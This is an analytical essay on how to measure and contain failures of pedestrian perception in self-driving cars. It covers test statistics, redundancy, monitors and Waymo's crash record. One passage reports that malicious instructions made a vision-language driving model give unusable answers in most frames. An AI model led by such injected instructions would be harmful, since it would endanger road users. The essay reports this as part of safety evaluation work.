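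That result also partly answers the complaint that synthetic effects look nothing like real ones, since crude simulations did prepare the network for real mud and glare. Michaelis and colleagues also found that detectors which improved on their synthetic corruptions improved on real rain and snow. Simulations are less reliable for ranking conditions. In the Passat study, three different fog simulations, applied to the same lidar recording, left the software with 95%, 88% and 77% of its original detections. Their designers had set the severity levels independently, which may account for some of the difference, but a developer who ran only one simulation would have reached a conclusion about fog that depended on which one it was. A few days of driving in real fog would help show which simulation is most accurate.

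Like averages over conditions, averages over groups of objects hide failures. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a method for making lidar detectors smaller and more robust. On corrupted data, it improved scores for 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset, detector and object type. The exception was one detector's pedestrian score on one dataset, which fell from 4.19 to 3.87 out of 100. At either score, the detector found hardly any pedestrians, which matters more than the small decline. Testers who report separate scores for pedestrians should also split them by clothing, distance and light.

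Another error is to leave failures out of the average. When a vision-language model gives a garbled answer with no usable path, the usual collision rate skips that frame. Liao and colleagues found that malicious instructions made one version of RoboDriveVLM give unusable answers in 2,916 of 5,689 frames, yet its collision rate fell from 0.14% to 0.10%. They proposed a correction that multiplies the ratio of the corrupted to the clean rate by 1 plus the share of unusable answers. The corrected figure was still only 101% of the clean one, although more than half the answers were unusable. It is safer to count every unusable answer as a failure.

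The lack of a known correct answer is the hardest of these problems to remove. *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, by Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan, notes that the cost of human labelling keeps hand-made test sets small, while the gap between simulation and reality weakens results from simulated worlds. Comparing a network with itself, as DeepTest and Hologram do, avoids both problems but reveals only changes in the output. If a detector misses a person in reflective strips in both the raw video and the blurred copy, the software flags nothing because the outputs agree. Testers therefore need some footage in which a person has marked every pedestrian, or a second sensor that detects people by other means.

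## Putting a number on how often it happens

Testers can use labelled footage to count the frames in which a detector misses a pedestrian, but they cannot infer from that count how often the car would hit somebody. That depends on how the misses cluster and how often each kind of encounter comes up in real driving.

### Why frame accuracy is not a safety figure

Suppose the detector in the running example misses 5% of pedestrian frames. If the misses were independent, it would miss ten in a row with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about once in 10¹³ tries. Six in a row, which is enough for a collision, would happen about once in 64 million tries, so the detector looks safe on this calculation.

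The calculation fails because misses in consecutive frames are not independent. A tenth of a second later, the pedestrian is wearing the same coat under the same street lamp, so whatever caused one miss will probably cause the next. In the extreme case, the detector misses the same one pedestrian in 20 in every frame, and ten misses in a row occur in one encounter out of 20.

Real detectors probably lie between these cases, where the problem is hard to see. Suppose a detector misses 4.95% of frames at random, and a trigger makes it miss every frame in one encounter out of 2,000. The overall miss rate is still 5.0%, but ten misses in a row now happen about once in 2,000 encounters. Eliminating these trigger failures would lower the miss rate by only 0.05 percentage points, which a tester could easily mistake for noise.

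Each encounter therefore counts as one trial, which fails if the detector misses more than five frames in a row.

### Three million clean encounters

Let *p* be the chance of a dangerous miss in one encounter. If encounters are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5% chance of happening:

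(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 clean encounters, the upper limit is 1%. To show at most one dangerous miss per million encounters, a team needs three million clean encounters.

Three million encounters of ten seconds each would fill nearly a year of continuous video. Ansys quotes 800 hours of labelling per hour of video, and at that rate marking the pedestrians would take 6.7 million hours. One dangerous miss would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, so the team would need 4.7 million encounters. In practice, the team would repair the detector after the miss and then have a different detector to test.

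The rule also requires testers to draw the trials at random from real use, reproduce the real environment and judge every outcome correctly, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They regard this as demanding even for a modest target such as one failure in 1,000. Repetition easily breaks the rule, because replaying one clip 3,000 times still counts as one trial. Having ten actors each cross a test track 300 times in the same jacket is closer to ten trials than to 3,000.

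### Working condition by condition

Testers can avoid waiting for a rare trigger by staging it. If condition *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of all encounters and causes a dangerous miss with probability *λᵢ* when it occurs, the overall rate is

λ = Σ wᵢ·λᵢ

Suppose reflective strips at night appear in one encounter in 2,000. The table shows how much risk this trigger alone could still contribute after a series of tests with no failures.

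| Clean trials under the trigger | 95% limit under the trigger | Dangerous misses per million encounters overall |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 1 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 0.1 |

Three hundred clean crossings on the track are still consistent with a failure rate five times the one-per-million target. Even with 1,500 clean crossings, this trigger could account for the entire target rate, leaving no room for failures from any other cause.

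Testing a trigger takes the same number of trials whether or not they are staged. Three million random encounters would contain about 1,500 people in strips, the same number as in the table, but staging saves the team from collecting the other 2,998,500 to find them. The team still needs evidence about ordinary encounters, which a fleet can gather from everyday driving.

The share *wᵢ* is an estimate. If reviewers find five people in strips among 10,000 recorded encounters, the best estimate is one in 2,000, but the 95% upper limit is about one in 950. At that upper limit, the 1,500 clean trials would be consistent with up to about two dangerous misses per million encounters. The share also changes with place and time. On a street outside a rail depot at the end of a shift, one pedestrian in 20 might wear strips, and the same test results would be consistent with up to 100 dangerous misses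 per million encounters.

### Methods built on the operational profile

A list of situations with their frequencies is an operational profile. Software reliability engineers used such profiles long before machine learning, and Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, adapted the idea to trained classifiers. They estimate the probability of misclassification per random input, which they define as

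λ = ∫ I(x)·Op(x) dx

Here *I(x)* is 1 if the network misclassifies input *x* and 0 otherwise, and *Op(x)* is the probability density of *x* being the next input. The paper calculates the integral by dividing the inputs into small cells and adding up the contribution of each cell, just as the sum above does for each condition.

They demonstrate the method on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network sorts points on a square into two classes. They divide the square into 250 × 250 cells, each smaller than the shortest distance between two points of different classes, so that each cell should have a single correct answer. They then estimate how often inputs fall in each cell from the density of the collected data, and how often the network errs there by testing points sampled inside the cell. Finally, they multiply the two estimates for each cell and add the products, carrying the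 uncertainty through to the total.

The network got 1.8% of its test points wrong. Its error rate averaged 0.30% across all cells, but the estimate weighted by the operational profile was 0.49%. The network made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common.

Photographs have too many pixels for this method, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the frequencies in that smaller space, and test a random sample of the cells around the collected images. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise objects such as a pipe and an oil barrel in a tank, and on a real wheeled robot that read traffic signs. Training the network on deliberately altered images lowered the estimated misclassification rate in most of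 their experiments. But on the wheeled robot, this training cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that such a loss can make a network less reliable overall.

The method can miss the failures that make a brittle detector dangerous. When a cell on the square contains no collected data, the method treats the network's own majority vote as the correct answer, so a region where the network is consistently wrong counts as a success. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if such "failure regions" exist, and suggest paying people to label more data. With photographs, the method samples only the surroundings of collected images, so if nobody has photographed a pedestrian in reflective strips, the estimate omits that case.

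The case studies also cover only classification. Dong and colleagues leave position, timing and tracking to later work, and in the underwater vehicle study they removed images containing more than one object. Their definition treats successive inputs as independent, but successive video frames are not independent.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, studied an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway with the help of a network, which estimates from camera images how far the aircraft has strayed from the centreline. Their statistical model accounts for time directly by making the aircraft's true position at each moment depend on its position and the network's estimates a moment earlier. They use the model to calculate the probability that the aircraft is within 2 m of the centreline.

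The same approach changes the estimate for pedestrians. Suppose a detector misses 5% of frames overall, but after one miss it has a 90% chance of missing the next frame. The chance of ten misses in a row is then 0.05 × 0.9⁹, or about one in 50. If misses were independent, it would be about one in 10¹³.

A probability from such a model can be misleading. When the inputs differ from the data used to build it, Asaadi and colleagues' model spreads its probability evenly over nine ranges of position. Seven of these lie within 2 m of the centreline, so the model would report a 78% chance that the aircraft was on course even when it had no useful information.

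### Starting from prior confidence

Engineers need much less testing if they already have good reasons to think a system contains no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby write that without such reasons, *n* hours of failure-free running give only about even odds of another *n* hours without failure. Conservative Bayesian inference combines failure-free test results with prior confidence in the design, and makes worst-case assumptions about everything else.

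Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults. In the other 5% of cases, it survives *n* hours with some unknown probability *x*. After *n* clean hours, the chance of surviving ten times as long again is

(0.95 + 0.05·x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05·x)

This probability is lowest when *x* is about 0.78, and even then it is 96%. The method uses that worst case, so Bloomfield and Rushby can say that *n* hours without a failure support a prediction for 10*n* more. They then add a step they call bootstrapping. A small fleet might need to run for only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 failure-free hours of testing are enough to launch it. Each year without a failure then supports a larger fleet in the next.

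Most of the confidence comes from the prior. If engineers are 50% sure that the system is fault-free, the same calculation gives about 60%, and if they are 10% sure, it gives about 16%. Engineers can become highly confident that conventional code is fault-free by examining its design. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for a trained network, whose inner workings nobody understands well enough. Trained detectors also normally fail some of their tests, so they are not fault-free. A developer could instead claim that a detector's failure rate is probably below some small value, but would need a reason to believe that before testing started.

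Koopman objects to bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated driving. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when engineers have justified their prior confidence. A pedestrian detector's good performance in its first year is not enough to make the bootstrapping argument apply to it.

### From 275 million miles to the fleets of 2026

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), they asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the rule of three gives

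3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, they would need 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting the cars into service.

For years the distance seemed out of reach. Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) estimated that the robotaxi companies had each driven perhaps one to three million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It was adding about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in July and reached around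 350 million by early December.

Driving the required distance is not enough to pass Kalra and Paddock's test, which also required that there be no deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles are still enough to estimate a rate, with a 95% upper limit of about one per 35 million miles, compared with one per 4.8 million for human drivers on comparable streets.

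### Crash rates against human drivers

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall, and fewer with pedestrians, with cyclists and with motorcyclists. Their crash rate was not significantly higher than that of human drivers in any of the 11 types.

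In *Rise of the machines*, which had been submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) ran an independent comparison with human drivers for IIHS. Until June 2025, operators had to report even trivial contact to the federal regulator, whereas human drivers often do not report crashes at all. The researchers therefore read 736 crash reports, judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and found that 22% of the crashes possibly met that standard. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 of these involved Waymo cars without a driver, in about 50 million miles.

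Insurance claims provide another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that compared Waymo's claims with those of ordinary drivers and with those of drivers in recent cars with modern safety features.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | What it counts | Rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
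| Waymo, company figures | 271.3 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% lower |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% lower (95% interval 87% to 99%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes a reasonable person would report | 68% lower |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | 92% lower, or 90% lower than for recent cars |

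All four show an advantage, but its size depends on the operational profile used for the human figure. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than that of human drivers, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different crashes, and Waymo also adjusts the human figure towards the streets its cars use most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. In Austin, they found a rate 4% above that of human drivers, on a small sample. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a Waymo study, found that human crash rates on surface streets peak between midnight and 4 a.m. and at weekends, so a taxi that works late should be compared with people driving late at night.

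The evidence on deaths is weaker than the evidence on injuries. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. With zero deaths in 50 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate is one per 17 million miles, more than four times the national rate of one per 74 million miles that Koopman and Widen cite.

Other operators do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage. However, a crash type can make up a larger share of the mix even when its rate is lower. Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of those expected from human drivers, yet Waymo's rate of these collisions is 48% lower than the human rate. Their share is larger because Waymo's rates of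 other crash types are even further below the human rates.

These comparisons don't measure brittleness, because a crash rate depends on the whole car, including whatever compensates for a detector's mistakes. Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes, against 93 expected, show that any remaining brittleness in its system rarely injures pedestrians on the streets where it operates, but not how often the detector fails.

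To turn the injury count into a rate per encounter, we need to know how often someone steps out in front of a car. If that happened once every 100 miles, the fleet would have had 2.7 million such encounters and injured someone in 2.6 per million. If it happened once every 1,000 miles, the rate would be ten times as high.

### Whether brittleness can have a rate

Engineers usually justify giving a failure rate to a network that always makes the same mistake by pointing out that the situations that trigger the mistake arise by chance. A detector that always misses people in strips will fail as often as such people step out. Some engineers object that a rate makes sense only for something that itself fails by chance, such as a memory chip. Dong and colleagues present their measure as an extension of the probability of failure on demand. Engineers already use that probability for conventional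 software, whose faults are also systematic.

*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* estimates a real-world accident rate from 118 selected 15-second test cases, weighted by importance, to avoid driving billions of miles. At 50 km/h, those cases add up to about 25 km of driving. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the weights, which cannot account for a trigger that appears in none of the 118 cases.

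The sceptics mostly accept that a failure rate exists but doubt that anyone can establish it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing cannot confirm rates as low as road safety needs. They think the public may expect self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which would bring the target close to the one for airliners, one failure per billion hours. Confirming that rate would take about 115,000 years of testing without a failure. They add that proofs of robustness do not help much, because what matters is whether the car perceives the world accurately.

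Koopman and Widen criticize forecasts that treat failures as random and independent. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a faulty update or a large power cut that darkens the traffic lights can affect hundreds of them at once. Machine learning is also brittle in novel situations, so a fleet could have an excellent record until such an event occurs. They also object to relying on the average alone, and imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses.

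The two sides disagree about whether the operational profile is complete. A team can count how often strips appear at night and test how often the detector misses them, and multiplying the two gives a meaningful rate for that software in that area. Neither number is known for a trigger that nobody has thought of, and testing under known conditions cannot put an upper limit on its rate. The practical approach is to report a rate for the listed triggers and a separate, much looser upper limit for everything else, which only real-world driving can tighten.

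### Situations nobody has seen

Driving tightens that limit at a rate that depends on how the unknown triggers are distributed. Two fleets might each encounter a dangerous unknown trigger once per million miles.

The first fleet faces ten possible triggers, each occurring once per 10 million miles. After 271 million miles, it has met each one about 27 times. If its developers fix the fault behind each trigger as it appears, the surprises will have stopped long before then.

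The second fleet has 10,000 possible triggers, each occurring once per 10 billion miles. After the same distance, it has also had about 271 surprises, but nearly all were different. Its developers have repaired fewer than 3% of the triggers, and surprises still arrive almost as often as on the first day. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, meaning many events that are each very rare but together are common.

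A developer can tell from its records which fleet it has. In 1953 I. J. Good published a rule, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. The rule divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of surprises. For the second fleet, before any repairs, the estimate is about 264 out of 271, or 97%. For the first, it is practically zero. The estimate depends on how finely the analysts sort surprises, so they should fix the categories before counting. For example, the same case could be counted as "odd clothing" or as "reflective strips on a dark coat".

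The rule measures only the surprises that somebody noticed. If a detector misses a person on the pavement and no harm results, the miss goes unrecorded unless another sensor or a reviewer catches it.

### What a software update does to past evidence

Every calculation so far assumes that the system under test stays the same. But developers of self-driving cars update their software often, and Koopman and Widen observe that it is hard to account for miles driven across several versions. Suppose ten versions had each driven an equal share of Waymo's 271.3 million miles, or about 27 million. Even if the newest version had no serious crashes, the upper limit on its serious-crash rate would be one per 9 million miles, which is about half the human rate instead of one-seventh.

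Discarding all the miles driven before an update would usually be too strict, because most updates leave most of the behaviour unchanged. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which, under plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety even if some repairs are imperfect. But because retraining can disturb responses it was not meant to affect, the developer has to show, for each condition, that the old evidence still applies to the new version.

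Recordings speed up part of this work. A team can run 1,500 recorded encounters with people wearing strips through the new network in a few hours and compare the results with the old ones. The recordings count as evidence only if nobody has used them for training. They cannot show how the new software would have driven, because a recording does not react to the car.

Repeated testing also weakens the evidence. A detector whose true failure rate equals the 95% limit supported by a clean run has a 5% chance of producing that clean run. If a team trains 20 such detectors and tests each on fresh encounters, the chance that at least one passes and can be released is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To avoid this, the team can choose its candidate on other data and save a sealed set of encounters for a single final test. Developers also learn something about the sealed set from each result, so they have to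 keep adding new encounters to it.

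## Containing the fault inside the vehicle

A detector can pass its sealed final test and still miss pedestrians on the road. The rest of the vehicle then has to keep the miss from becoming a collision. Developers can add other sensors, a simple check on the planner, monitors that raise an alarm, limits on where the car drives, a safe stop, and people who help remotely. All of these cost money or reduce service, and several can fail for the same reason as the detector.

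### Two channels with shared causes

Engineers often protect against an unreliable part by adding a second one. Suppose one channel detects pedestrians with cameras and another with lidar, and the car brakes if either reports a person. Each channel dangerously misses one encounter in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss in one encounter in a million (0.001 × 0.001), the target from the previous section.

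If a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that also defeats the other channel, both miss together in 0.1 × 0.001 of encounters, or about one in 10,000. These common-cause failures make the pair miss 100 times as often as in the first calculation. Even if engineers removed every miss that affects only one channel, the pair would still fail once in 10,000 encounters.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general formula. If each channel fails with a small probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their failures (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), then

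P(both fail) ≈ ρ·p + p²

With *p* at 0.001 and *ρ* at 0.1, the result is again about one in 10,000.

Redundancy appeals to developers partly because it could reduce testing. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for sensing channels that work separately, and assumes that if each fails with probability p, both fail with probability p². On that assumption, a team could support the one-in-a-million target with about 3,700 clean encounters per channel instead of three million for the whole system. But the team would also have to show that the channels fail independently, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

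They also measured the correlation between the errors of small image-classification networks. For two networks trained on the same pictures of handwritten letters, it was 0.71. Changing the architecture or the random starting weights made almost no difference, but training on separate pictures lowered it to about 0.58. On small colour photographs, separate training data lowered it from about 0.74 to 0.66. A special training objective could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the networks then made more errors.

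A camera and a lidar differ from each other far more than two networks reading the same letters do. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector over the same recorded street scenes and noted which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The fourth column below is the product of the two miss rates, which is how often both detectors would miss the same object if their misses were independent.

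| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| Cars | 42.6% | 28.3% | 12.1% | 23.0% |
| All objects within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All objects beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

The second sensor helps, since the camera alone missed 57.9% of pedestrians and the pair missed 37.1%. But the two sensors miss the same objects more often than they would by chance, with a correlation of about 0.31 for pedestrians and 0.49 for cars. If a correlation of 0.31 also held for two channels that each miss one encounter in 1,000, both would miss the same encounter about once in 3,200.

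That extrapolation is shaky. The percentages count single frames, and many of the objects are distant or partly hidden, often from both sensors at once. A detection in slightly the wrong place can also count as a miss. Cao and colleagues did not separate the results by weather or light. They also left radar for later work, so the table does not show how often a radar would have found the pedestrians that both detectors missed.

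Radar should help in some conditions, such as when direct sunlight blinds a camera but the radar keeps measuring distances. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives this example and also describes faults that redundancy does not cover. Software can freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines them, and a calibration fault can shift the positions of objects while every sensor appears healthy.

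If either channel can trigger the brakes, the car reacts to the phantom pedestrians of both. If both must agree, it ignores most phantoms, but a miss by either is enough to cause a collision, and the miss rate rises to about one in 500. A single network that takes in data from all the sensors counts as one channel. The fused model in the darkness test relied heavily on its cameras, which shows why developers should not treat such a network as redundant.

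### A simple checker for a complex planner

In the doer/checker pattern, a complex "doer" proposes a path and a much simpler "checker" allows it or intervenes. A fallback, usually a controlled stop, takes over when the doer's proposals fail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses this pattern for its reference vehicle, with a checker that evaluates both intermediate and final outputs. The idea is older than self-driving cars. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei et al., 2023) cites Sha's Simplex architecture and a naval aviation design in which a monitor predicts the aircraft's state and switches to deterministic guidance if the aircraft is about to leave its permitted envelope.

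Engineers can specify a checker even though they cannot specify a pedestrian detector. The rule "always leave enough room to stop" needs only the stopping-distance formula. In the running example, the checker would reject any path that brings the car within 23 m of an obstacle at 50 km/h. A program this small fits the ordinary software rules of ISO 26262, so the developer can concentrate the strictest work on it.

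The checker can reject unsafe paths only if it has the obstacles' positions. If it uses the doer's object list and the doer has missed a pedestrian wearing reflective strips, the checker will approve a path through that pedestrian. Giving the checker its own, simpler perception helps only in part. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) points out that a monitor less complex than the main channel can detect only some of that channel's errors. The paper's monitor looks for critical errors in position and speed. A position error of about 1 m can place an object in the wrong lane, and a speed error of about 3 m/s can make a walking pedestrian appear to be standing still.

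*Certified Control* (2021) avoids most of this difficulty by requiring the main controller, which can use any trained model, to provide evidence that its proposed action is safe. The monitor only checks this evidence, so it can be small enough for engineers to verify formally. In the running example, the evidence might be a set of lidar points showing bare road for the next 23 m. If a person is standing there, the controller cannot produce those points, even if its detector did not recognise the person. However, the vehicle would brake needlessly wherever the evidence is hard to collect, for instance on a wet road that returns few laser points.

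Needless interventions can tempt developers to weaken a checker, much as concern about false alarms led to Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe. Measuring how often interventions are right is also hard, because braking can prevent the accident that would have shown it was necessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes one way around this, in which researchers record simulated runs without the monitor and then replay them with it on.

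### Monitors that raise an alarm

Some monitors check the trained model instead of the planned path. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides them into three types. An ODD monitor checks whether the vehicle is still in the conditions its developer specified. An out-of-distribution monitor flags inputs unlike the training data, and an out-of-model-scope monitor tries to flag inputs on which this particular model will fail. The last two can produce different results because a model may process an unfamiliar image correctly or fail on a familiar one.

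In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) ran the detector YOLOv8 on a set of everyday photographs, where it found 64.3% of the people. They then tested whether three standard methods for spotting unfamiliar input could identify the photographs in which YOLOv8 had missed somebody. The methods scored between 52.5 and 54.3 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

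Zimmermann and colleagues' own monitor scored 92.9. It compares YOLOv8's internal signals with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model. They trained the monitor on photographs labelled by whether YOLOv8 had found everyone, so that the two sets of signals match when YOLOv8 succeeds and diverge when it fails. They set the alarm threshold to reject 5% of the photographs in which YOLOv8 had found everyone.

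| Test photographs | People found, no monitor | People found in accepted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |

Even in everyday scenes, the detector missed about 15% of the people in photographs that the monitor accepted. The improvement was small in bad weather, and the photographs were not driving footage. The monitor also requires a second large network to run alongside the detector, and Zimmermann and colleagues left the resulting delay for later work.

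At ten frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average, which is too many for a car that brakes at every alarm. The car could wait for several alarms in a row before braking, but false alarms cluster as misses do, and waiting takes time. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) analyzes this trade-off for software that predicts where other road users will go. Its monitor tracks the prediction error as the true paths unfold, and it reacts later when the limit on false alarms is stricter. The car in the running example can spare five frames, so a monitor that waits for six consecutive alarms reacts too late.

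The alarm is more useful if it comes before a pedestrian is in view. It does not locate a missed person, but it lets the car slow down. At 30 km/h, the example car stops in about 10 m. Its detector could then miss a pedestrian 30 m ahead for 24 frames and still leave room to stop, compared with five frames at the higher speed. An early alarm is practical in fog or heavy rain, which last long enough for the car to adjust its speed. It helps less when the problem is a pedestrian's jacket, because the car cannot detect the problem until the pedestrian is already in view.

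Monitors that need less computation look only at the model's outputs. Dario and colleagues cite one that flags objects of implausible size, labels that flip and objects that suddenly disappear. It might have caught the changing classifications in Tempe, but it cannot flag a pedestrian whom the detector never found. The model's own confidence is the simplest signal, but a poor one. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence, for example, did not change in simulated glare. In Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, two networks' errors coincided almost perfectly on the images where both were most confident, so comparing their answers would not have exposed those errors.

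### When one network drives

Most of these checks assume a modular system, which passes an object list, tracks and predictions from one stage to the next. An end-to-end model may produce only a path, so monitors for flipping labels or prediction error would have nothing to check. Zimmermann and colleagues made their training labels by comparing the detector's boxes with the people in each photograph, so a model that outputs only a path would need a different definition of failure, such as passing too close to somebody.

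End-to-end models may avoid some failures. A network with no separate classification stage can't lose an object's tracking history because the object's class changed, as happened in Tempe. But it is difficult to show that the network hasn't learned an equivalent mistake.

Developers have responded partly by making models produce more output. NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested in 2026, writes an explanation alongside its path. An engineer can read the explanation after an incident, but a checker in the car would need to establish that the path follows from it. When a model writes its path as text, as RoboDriveVLM did in 2025, simple software can at least recognise a garbled answer. The fallback then has to handle every frame the checker rejects, which was more than half of the frames in the test with malicious instructions.

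Fusion networks usually learn how much to rely on each sensor, and nobody can read the result from their weights. Cao and colleagues instead built a map that shows how reliable the camera and the lidar should be at each position around the car, calculated from distance, direction and the density of laser points. Engineers can look up any position before deployment and compare the figure with test results. Adding the map to four existing fusion detectors raised their average precision by 0.1 to 1.3 points, with the smallest gain in the detector that already adapted its fusion most. The network can still adjust how strongly it uses the map, so the map doesn't fully explain its decisions.

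A checker can test the final path whatever the network's design, but it relies more on its own evidence about obstacles because there is no object list to compare that evidence with.

### Driving in fewer places

A developer can also contain a weakness by keeping the car away from the conditions that trigger it, which works well when a map or a weather forecast can identify them in advance. In May 2026 Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

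Temporary hazards are harder to exclude, since the car has to recognise them before it can avoid them. After its cars had repeatedly driven into freeway construction zones, Waymo paused freeway rides in several cities in May to improve the software, and it recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. In November, three of its cars entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said these incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. On 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety".

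The ban is much broader than the weakness, since most stretches of freeway have no roadworks on a given day. However, a map that reliably separates freeways from streets still cannot list every closure that a crew sets up overnight. Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and it temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets. The DMV will lift the ban only after Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action.

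### Stopping and asking for help

If the car cannot continue safely, it can stop. A stationary car will not run into anyone, but another vehicle may hit it, and it may block a lane, a tram or an ambulance. Stopping can also harm someone directly, as when a robotaxi that had struck a pedestrian pulled over with her underneath.

Remote assistance is supposed to keep such stops short by helping with doubtful cases that the software flags. At Waymo, the car sends a question to an employee, who can confirm, for example, that it is safe to cross a junction. This cannot contain a missed pedestrian, because nothing prompts the car to send a question about a person it has not detected. Even if it did send one, the car in the running example would travel at least 13.9 m in the second or more that an answer would take.

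It also depends on someone being free to answer. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 people are on duty at any time for Waymo's whole fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 per person on duty.

That ratio may be ample when requests arrive independently. Suppose each takes two minutes to answer, so 70 people can handle 35 a minute. If requests rise to 45 a minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait almost nine minutes. A cause that affects many cars at once can therefore defeat remote assistance for all of them, because they rely on the same staff.

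### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes ask a remote employee for confirmation first. Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests had created a backlog and added to congestion.

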